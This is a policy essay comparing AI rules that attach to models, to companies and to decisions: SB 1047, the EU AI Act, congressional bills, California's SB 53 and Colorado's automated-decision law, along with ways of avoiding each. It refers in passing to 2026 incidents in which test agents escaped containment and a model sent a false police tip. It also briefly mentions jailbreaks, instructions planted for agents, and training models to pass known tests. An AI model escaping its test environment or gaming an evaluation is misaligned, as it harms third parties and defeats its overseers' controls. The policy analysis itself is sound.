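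The bill addressed only extreme harms. It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person. Other comparably grave harms counted too.

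Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable one of the listed harms, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for those other purposes. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

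Wang and colleagues criticised the pre-release assessment, but the earlier duties matter more for incidents like those of 2026. A developer that was only testing an agent would not have needed the assessment, but it would have needed security, a means of shutdown and a protocol. It would also have had to report an escape that demonstrably increased the risk of one of the listed harms, though a false tip on a police website would have been very unlikely to qualify.

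Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. A broader trigger would answer that objection. Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting or used it for critical decisions. This is an objection to regulating models rather than uses, so changing the trigger's numbers could not resolve it. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

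### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning roughly the most capable models, whose effects on health, safety or fundamental rights could spread widely. It adds four duties to those that other general-purpose developers have:

- **Evaluation.** The developer must evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses, and must document that testing.
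- **Risk reduction.** It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its sale or its use.
- **Incident reports.** It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- **Security.** It must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

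The article leaves more to judgment than SB 1047 did, with no damage figures, no 72-hour limit and no explicit ban on releasing a dangerous model. But since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk.

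The testing incidents have raised the question of whether these duties apply before a model goes on sale. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, and they have considerable support in the text. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before then. However, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development.

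An agent that escapes from a closed test onto a live website fits neither reading well, because the company meant to run a simulation but the agent acted in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which suggests that legislators were thinking of planned trials, not escapes. The exemption gives less protection to tests of models already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had been available since October 2025 when it sent the tip in Philadelphia. If the exemption does cover unreleased models, the EU's model-level law will miss much of the danger that best justifies such a law.

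### Proposals in Congress

Several American proposals would explicitly cover the period before release. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups cited the summer's incidents and asked for mandatory, independent examination of models before a company deploys them, even internally.

Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that Reuters had learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have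 challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the same committee, released her own framework on 7 October. Under it, the federal standards agency NIST would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that the model met the standards. Cantwell's list of risks includes agents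 that escape secure testing environments. She also wants human oversight of consequential AI, so her framework combines rules on models with rules on uses. So far it is a set of principles with no bill text. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws.

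Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed more extensive rules. In September he had argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and on 30 November he outlined a law for that purpose in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or deployed one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block internal training and use as well as releases. In October Anthropic had favoured a narrower power, according to *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026). A confidential draft that Politico obtained would have let the government block a model only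 if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The model's capability would trigger this rule, but the rule would restrict only one use of the model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the idea is promising but too mild. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with a wide range.

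Amodei runs one of the companies the law would bind, and he acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. But similar ideas were in Congress within days. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

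| Bill | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | The Commerce Secretary could block a release | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | A full licensing system |
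| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could help a company in Hugging Face's position. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said he expected the administration to veto anything Congress enacted (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Even so, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

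### What a test before release can miss

Nearly all these designs depend on tests, and critics doubt that a test before release can show enough. *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026), a Fortune commentary, questions whether tests can cover tools not yet invented, and raises the same doubt about harmful tasks and settings. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the AI companies Databricks and Arena, notes that everyone is capable of crime, yet the state punishes acts and doesn't lock people up for their abilities.

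The comparison with people is weaker than the point about testing. A flaw in a model can appear in every copy at once, whereas one person can commit only a limited number of crimes. The state also makes pilots and surgeons qualify before they start work, and Stoica himself accepts tests before release as a baseline. But supporters of model-level rules concede that tests miss things. Anderljung and Korinek note that OpenAI's GPT-3 was widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to ask the model to "think step-by-step", so anyone who tested it earlier would have underestimated it.

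This makes the burden of proof important. Anderljung and Korinek suggested that developers of the riskiest models should have to convince a regulator that the risks were acceptable. Under that rule, a strict regulator could refuse almost every model if no test can rule out a dangerous ability. If the government has to prove danger instead, it may let through a model whose worst abilities nobody has yet found. Lifland supports a power to block models, but he thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment.

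Supporters reply that a model-level rule can continue to apply after release. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, developers would keep evaluating their models after release and publish regular risk reports. A standing government team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine developers' safety practices. In an emergency, senior officials could order a developer to halt a model's development or internal use, or to withdraw it from service. Any such order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

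The reply answers much of Stoica's objection, since he also wants evaluation to continue after release, but two difficulties remain. Testing can itself cause harm, as the 2026 incidents showed, so a law that requires developers to test agents with more tools in more realistic settings must also require them to contain the tests. And later testing helps little once a developer has published a model's weights, because a regulator that finds a new danger a year afterwards cannot recall the model. Cantwell's framework calls for special standards for open-source models but leaves NIST to decide what those standards require.

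## The case for rules on the companies that build models

Much of what supporters of model-level rules ask of developers concerns how a company runs itself and has little to do with any particular model. Examples include protecting weights from theft, keeping tests contained and checking how staff use unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should apply to the company. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) They would keep some rules on models and uses. Their proposal concerns the new dangers of the most advanced AI, which five to ten American firms build, and leaves out narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims.

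### A trigger based on spending

Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on "covered artificial intelligence research and development", or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data so that they can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another sum, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a test of the models a company has trained.

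The definition still describes a technology and mentions deep neural networks, so the trigger is not fully technology-neutral. But the trigger does not depend on how much computation went into any one model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an increasingly poor proxy for what the model can do.

They leave open how strict the duties should be. The lightest version would only require a covered company to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. Under the strictest, the government would supervise the company as closely as a nuclear power station, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

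A company-level trigger also makes some duties easier to write. If a developer must disclose the dangers of each new model, somebody has to define "new", which is hard because developers are always retraining, combining and adjusting existing models. Under a company-level rule, the developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions that came up between those reports. Regulators would no longer need to count models, but they would still have to define which decisions are major.

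### Dangers that belong to no single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan support their proposal with several hypothetical cases. In one, a developer discovers a training method that makes models far more powerful, but guards it badly, and a foreign government steals the method to build its own model. A rule on how the developer handles its models would not have applied, because the government took no weights and the developer's models are as safe as before. Legislators could try to regulate the secret directly, but they would have to describe what makes such a method dangerous, which might reveal the method.

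In another case, the developer fails to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that keep its internal work safe. Managers could do similar damage by quietly abolishing a committee that was supposed to oversee them.

The last case involves a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Each might look acceptable when tested alone, yet the agent could carry out a plan using the weaker model's information. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel, none of which comes near a compute threshold.

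The two-model case is the weakest argument for changing the trigger, because a model-level rule could require developers to test a model together with the tools and other models it will be able to use. The stolen method and the saboteur are stronger arguments, because no test of a model would reveal them. The real incidents of 2026, such as the escapes from tests and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, also support Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a company has to provide better containment and monitoring for all its models.

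### More like a bank than a drug?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like the drug industry. American law regulates drugs mainly one product at a time. Once a company has shipped a drug, it usually can't do anything that makes that drug more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's own procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so many of the rules on banks depend on the size and character of the institution.

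The case for regulating the company is right about a chatbot that its developer runs as an online service. The developer can at any time rewrite the system prompt, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or stop investigating suspicious accounts without changing the model's weights. Outsiders can change the risk too, by finding a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) or by planting instructions on a web page for an agent to read. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses use the same service, one successful attack could disrupt many of them at once, as the failure of a large bank does.

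A model with open weights is more like the drug, because its developer gives up control of it on publication. The most important decision about such a model is whether to publish it, and checking the model itself before release would do more for safety than supervising its developer for years.

The contrast between the two industries is also less sharp than the comparison suggests, since drug regulators inspect factories as well as approving drugs. Bank supervisors can measure a bank's capital, the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do, and order the bank to raise more. Nobody has a comparable number for an AI developer's safety, so its supervisors would have to rely much more on judgment.

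### What regulators tried in finance

Financial regulators have argued for years over whether to supervise institutions or activities. In 2008 the failure or near-failure of companies that were not ordinary banks, such as the insurer AIG and the investment bank Lehman Brothers, helped cause a worldwide crisis. Congress then created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators, and gave it two powers. It could place an individual company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, or recommend stricter rules for an activity, regardless of which companies engaged in it (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, *Complementary Macroprudential Regulation of Nonbank Entities and Activities*).

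The Council placed four companies under supervision, three of them insurers, and that supervision later ended for all four. It used its power to make recommendations about activities even less. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* found only one such recommendation, made in 2012, which led to reforms of money market funds two years later. Agencies do not have to follow these recommendations.

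Since then the policy has changed with the party in power. In 2017 a Treasury report urged regulators to focus on risky activities instead of risky firms. Insurers had long wanted this, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Case Against Activity-Based Financial Regulation* (2017). The Council adopted that approach in 2019, and the Biden administration dropped it in 2023. In March 2026 the Council proposed to bring it back. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) says the change would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the Council would designate a company only when rules on activities could not deal with the risk, or had not done so. It would also have to compare the costs and benefits first.

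These reversals are a reason not to let officials choose companies one by one, because a later administration can easily undo their choices. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids this problem by automatically covering any company that spends more than $1 billion, a rule that only legislators could change.

Supporters of each approach have a failure to explain. Money and Banking (2017), an economics blog, argued that what a firm does matters more than its size, and that stricter capital rules for large banks may push risk into other parts of the financial system. Something like this happened after the financial crisis, when regulators made banks hold more capital. Private credit funds and mortgage companies that take no deposits took over a good deal of lending to businesses and home buyers. The capital rules were not the only cause, but lending moved as critics of institution-based rules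 had predicted.

AIG is the best example in favor of rules on companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that ordinary insurance is not usually thought to threaten the financial system. A regulator who looked only at AIG's insurance business would therefore have had little reason to worry. The danger came from another part of the company, which had used AIG's credit to guarantee vast amounts of mortgage debt. A rule on such guarantees could have caught the problem if regulators had foreseen it. A supervisor responsible for the whole company would have had a better chance of noticing how its businesses endangered one another, which is also the point of the two-model case.

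The IMF (2014) set out the logic in a grid of company types and activities. A rule on one type of company misses an activity that moves to another type of company, and a rule on one activity misses companies that switch to another activity. *Fintech regulation* (2021), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), argued that there is "a strong case for relying more, and not less, on entity-based rules", especially for large technology companies that offer financial services. The record in finance therefore supports using company-level rules alongside other rules, but gives little support to using them alone.

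### California's two triggers

California's SB 53 bases a company's duties on both the computation used to train its models and its revenue. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train one. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

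| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
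| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation of these duties | No | Yes |

A smaller frontier developer must publish the basic facts and report incidents, but the law's civil penalty does not apply to it. It must also respect the law's whistleblower protections, which employees can enforce in court.

SB 53 deals with only some of the dangers on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list. A large developer's plan must explain how the company prevents insiders and outsiders from altering or taking unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. But the law has no specific requirement to protect training methods. It covers harm that a frontier model causes together with other software if the frontier model contributed materially. If a large developer joined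 a hundred smaller models into one dangerous system, and none took more than 10^26 operations to train, the law would not apply to that system. So the revenue test determines which developers have the heavier duties, but those duties still concern frontier models.

New York considered a test closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. New York later replaced this spending test with California's revenue test.

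The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, again used spending as a criterion. To count as "large", a developer would need to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over the previous three years. Large developers would have to publish a risk plan and hire an independent auditor every year. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also face assessments by licensed outside organisations.

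### Cheap models and foreign developers

A trigger based on money will miss a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives one reason to expect this. If progress comes to depend less on enormous training runs, many more companies may be able to build frontier models, and regulators will no longer be able to rely on watching a few well-known firms.

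*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a Michigan bill that would cover a model costing more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for models in the past year. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. The experiments leading up to it seem to have cost far more, so a rule that considers a company's total spending may cover a serious developer that a rule based on the cost of one model alone would miss.

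Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers. Governments might restrict who may possess powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. They argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies first. That is a good reason for a company-level rule, but the rule would not protect anyone from the developers it leaves out.

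Lawmakers could let a regulator extend the rules to a small developer when its model proves dangerous. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model below the compute threshold. California considered a weaker provision that would have had the attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers, but covering them would still have required a new law. The legislature dropped the provision. The history of the Oversight Council suggests that officials will rarely use such a power and that companies will fight it.

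The objection about foreign developers is less useful for choosing between triggers, because a company abroad with no staff or assets in California can ignore a fine from the state's attorney general whether the rule's threshold is set in dollars or in computing operations.

### Splitting a company and measuring its money

A developer might also divide its research among several companies so that each stays below $1 billion. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on how to define frontier AI, recalled that bank customers did something similar, breaking up large payments to avoid a US rule on reporting transactions above $10,000. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates, but affiliation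 depends on control. A start-up that gets its money and computing from a much larger company, without being controlled by it, would count as separate even if the two worked closely together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that spending is also a proxy, but argue that it is more durable because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow the changes. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test can also cover companies with nothing to sell. A laboratory with no revenue could spend $3 billion of investors' money on a dangerous model without becoming a large developer under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it either, because of the $50 million revenue condition, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would apply as soon as the laboratory planned to spend enough.

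Spending is harder to verify than revenue, though. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can hide much of their work if the rules let them leave out discarded experiments and repeated computations. A yearly total for the whole company reduces this problem somewhat, because nobody has to decide which model a failed experiment belonged to. The company must still decide which costs count as AI research, and a firm such as Google, whose data centres also run its search engine, could argue about many of them.

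A rich company could also cross the line by spending heavily on models that turn out to be mediocre. If it then has to pay for inspectors and wait for approval, a rival with a better model and a smaller budget gains an advantage. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), another BIS paper, rejects the common view that rules against systemic risk must treat competitors alike. Unequal treatment is easier to defend when a large firm's failure would do more damage, as when millions of businesses depend on its service. It is much harder to defend when the danger is a biological weapon, because a model that helps to make one is just as dangerous when a small company builds it.

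## How each kind of rule is avoided

Treating rival companies unequally matters more when a company can choose whether a rule covers it. The company can change its product until the rule's wording no longer fits, or change only how it describes the product, and neither makes anyone safer. Some of these loopholes exist because of where the rule attaches, such as to the model or to the decision. Others exist because the rule names a technology, and they would remain if the rule attached somewhere else.

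### A different method or a slightly smaller number

A rule that names a technique stops working when people change techniques, as happened with the EU's law on genetically modified crops. Colorado's legislators mostly avoided this. Their 2026 law covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that helps someone decide about an individual. A bank therefore can't escape the law by replacing a language model with an old-fashioned scoring program. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Levi and Ghaemmaghami observe that the definition never mentions AI, and they think the drafters wanted to avoid the label of an AI law.

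The exemptions are less neutral. A spreadsheet is exempt if it needs human analysis and doesn't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. A landlord who scores tenants with a formula may therefore be outside the law if the formula is in a spreadsheet, but is probably covered if it runs in a purpose-built program. Databases are exempt without any conditions. The law's predecessor, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), also exempted a list of technologies, but not when they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The 2026 list doesn't include that limit, so a vendor now has a reason to call a product that filters job applicants a database, though a court could disregard the label.

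The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants to narrow the law further. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on the Chamber's behalf to confirm that the law does not cover tools applying "deterministic, pre-set human criteria", such as fixed cutoffs, because they exercise no discretion. That seems harmless for a filter that checks whether applicants have a driving licence, but a company could use machine learning to find the cutoff. A model might learn from old personnel files that people who live more than 12 miles away tend to quit sooner. If a manager then put a 12-mile limit into a simple filter and stopped using the model, the filter would still reject people based on the model's finding, and the company would owe them nothing under the law.

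People avoid numerical limits differently, by staying just below them, as the bank customers did when they split payments to stay under $10,000. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop about 5% early and stay outside California's SB 53 with a model that was hardly less capable. California does count the computation used in later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing the work into two stages. Staying just below the threshold helps less in the EU, because the AI Office can still designate a model that falls below it.

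Rules on uses can have numerical limits too. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply only to businesses that have at least about $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no size limit.

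Developers can also meet a requirement without serving its purpose. If a law requires a model to pass a known test, a developer can train it on similar problems until it passes. Passing then shows little about how the model behaves in other situations. Using outside evaluators who keep their tests secret partly solves this. Rules on decisions can be avoided in the same way, since a lender required to run one prescribed test for discrimination could adjust its scoring to pass that test.

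### Saying that a human decided

A company can argue that a law on automated decisions doesn't apply because a person made the decision. This argument works under California's regulations if the person, like the loan officer in Sacramento, weighed the output and was free to reject it. The argument is harder to make under Colorado's law, which applies when an output is more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor in the decision and also affects the outcome. But the legislators did not say how small a factor must be to be negligible, and they left the attorney general to clarify when a tool "materially influences" a decision.

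The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two tests for whether a factor is negligible. Under the first, a factor is negligible only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and a larger effect is not negligible just because other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor is negligible if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may be negligible if other information played a significantly larger role.

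The difference matters most in close cases. Imagine an employer that gives candidates up to 85 points for an interview and a work sample, and adds up to 15 points from an automated score:

| Candidate | Points from people | Points from the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 12 | 72 |

B gets the job, although A would have gotten it without the tool. The first standard would cover A's rejection because 15 points are more than trivial. Under the second, the employer could argue that people's judgment played a significantly larger role than the tool did, and A might have no rights under the law. An employer could therefore avoid the second standard by adding human steps to its process while still letting the tool decide close contests.

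Both versions contained a presumption to help applicants, who can't see what happened inside the company. The state would presume material influence if the tool had produced something like a score or ranking of the person, the decision-maker had reviewed that output (or the company had used it to screen what the decision-maker saw), and the outcome was consistent with it. The company could then offer evidence to the contrary.

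By October the department had chosen the second standard, which Crenshaw welcomed. But he objected that the presumption confused correlation with causation, because it would catch a trained reviewer who independently reached the same correct conclusion as the tool. He is right that agreement proves little. If a tool and a recruiter both assess applicants well, they will agree about most of them even if they work independently. The presumption is still reasonable because only the company has the evidence.

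A better test is what the recruiter would have decided without the score. The best evidence of that is a judgment the recruiter recorded before seeing the tool's output. The August notice included this evidence, but only under the standard the department later rejected. Under the second standard, a company could cite a review of substantial other information, an outcome consistent with that information, and a decision-maker with enough authority and knowledge to decide. A recruiter could meet all these conditions and still have followed the score, because most files contain something consistent with a rejection. The October draft also accepted other evidence from the time of the decision, so a recorded judgment would presumably still help, but the company wouldn't need one.

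The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes parts of the adopted text. As quoted, the presumption that a score mattered appears to apply as soon as the employer has reviewed it, whether or not the outcome agrees with the score. One of the rules' examples is a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies to this manager, who can probably rebut it with evidence of how they reviewed the candidates, but a manager who just hires the first name on a ranked list can't.

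The adopted rules also count it as evidence if the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review. This may be the most useful addition, because time is easier to check than anyone's state of mind. For example, a recruiter who reviewed 200 applications in 40 minutes spent an average of 12 seconds on each. The rules also count a decision that went against the tool's output as evidence. That makes sense for the person concerned, but it would be a poor general defence because a company could occasionally overrule the tool to build up a record.

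None of this has been tried in practice, and Staney reports that the rules are not yet final. A court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI also suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

### Whether reviewers correct the tool

The human-decision exemption makes sense only if people with enough time, knowledge and authority tend to correct bad advice from a machine. Research gives little reason to expect that. In 2022 the scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms, and he concluded that people were generally unable to do what the policies required. Some reviewers accept a tool's mistakes, and others overrule its correct advice. Green also warned that requiring human oversight can make a faulty tool look acceptable and let the officials who chose it avoid blame. He studied public bodies, though, and a private recruiter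 who has to work with the person she hires may be more careful.

Colorado's law gives human reviewers two different roles. An early review may help a company show that the tool did not materially influence the decision, and that the company therefore owes the applicant nothing under the law. If the tool did materially influence a refusal, the applicant can ask for a later review. That reviewer must be trained, must consider the primary evidence, must have enough information to understand the tool's limitations, and must not "default to the system output". According to Staney, the adopted rules also bar AI from assisting in this review. Neither the August standards nor the
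passages Staney quotes require the earlier reviewer to understand how the tool goes wrong.

A company that rejects thousands of people may find a careful first review cheaper than sending thousands of explanations and reviewing cases again on request. The law has hardly failed if those first reviews are real, because more applicants will have had a person read their file. But if the company only produces forms claiming that a person did, applicants lose both the careful reading and the right to ask for another. Having reviewers record their judgments before they see the score would help the attorney general tell real reviews from false ones, though it would also use up much of the time the company bought the tool to save.

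### When somebody else produces the score

Companies can also split a decision between them so that neither seems to have automated it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered an example in December 2023 involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA could say it only supplied a number, while the lender could say it had made the decision itself.

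The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain a decision. The ruling moved the trigger from the refusal to the score, but it still depends on how much the lender relied on the score. A lender whose staff can show that they gave real weight to other information may still take the score outside the ruling.

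Colorado has met the same problem in hiring. The Colorado Department of Law acknowledged that the statute doesn't explicitly address companies that rely on a tool run by someone else. In its example, a staffing agency runs a tool for an employer, so the agency could say that it hired nobody and the employer could say that it ran no tool. The department's draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have defined "deploy" as using a tool in a way that materially influences a consequential decision. An employer that hired from the agency's ranked list would fit that definition even if it never opened the software. Colorado's draft would therefore have covered the company that used the score, whereas the European court's ruling covered the company that made it.

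Where duties are split between developers and deployers, a deployer can also use ignorance as a defence. The Colorado General Assembly required a deployer to give a rejected applicant details such as the sources of the personal data used, but only as far as the developer has supplied them. A company whose vendor supplied few details would therefore have less to disclose. The October draft of the rules tried to prevent this by presuming that a deployer knows where its vendor gets information. Crenshaw replied that companies with many suppliers often can't trace every source, and asked that they be required to name only their direct suppliers of data. His proposal would be easier to follow, but a company could then hide a doubtful source by buying the data through an intermediary.

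### A recruiter with a general chatbot

Suppose a recruiter in Colorado Springs has 200 applications for one warehouse manager job. Her company has no hiring software, so she pastes the applications into a general-purpose chatbot whose terms forbid customers to use its output in hiring decisions. If we ignore those terms, the company's obligations to the applicants depend on what she types.

| What she asks for | Probable treatment under Colorado's law | What is doubtful |
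|---|---|---|
| A translation of a letter written in Spanish | Exempt | Very little |
| A five-line summary of each application | Exempt if it contains only facts | Whether a remark such as "limited experience" is still part of a summary |
| The applications in order of years of experience | Exempt if this is "organising" | Whether the order is also a ranking |
| The ten best applicants | Covered, because the tool ranks and recommends | Whether she can show that she decided independently |

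Summaries are a doubtful case because the Colorado General Assembly exempted them twice, in different words. One provision exempts a tool if a person uses it "solely" to summarise, organise, translate or otherwise present information for human review. The other exempts summarising only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. In the August draft, "other inference" meant an opinion, a characterisation or any other conclusion that is not objective. "Held three jobs in four years" would therefore be a summary, and "seems unreliable" would be an inference. To stay outside the law, a recruiter could tell the chatbot to report only facts, which would be some improvement.

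But a summary can also do harm by leaving something out. If the chatbot reduces two pages to five lines and omits an applicant's six years in charge of an army supply depot, the recruiter may reject him without having read any opinion about him. The text on inferences doesn't clearly cover omissions, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect one.

The company has a much weaker argument if the recruiter asks the chatbot for the ten best of 200 applicants. She never opens the other 190 applications, so the company can't claim that she judged them independently. She interviews the ten and hires one. The company has a much better case that she judged the other nine independently, because she read their applications, met them and rejected them despite the chatbot's recommendation.

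### Saying that the tool was not meant for this

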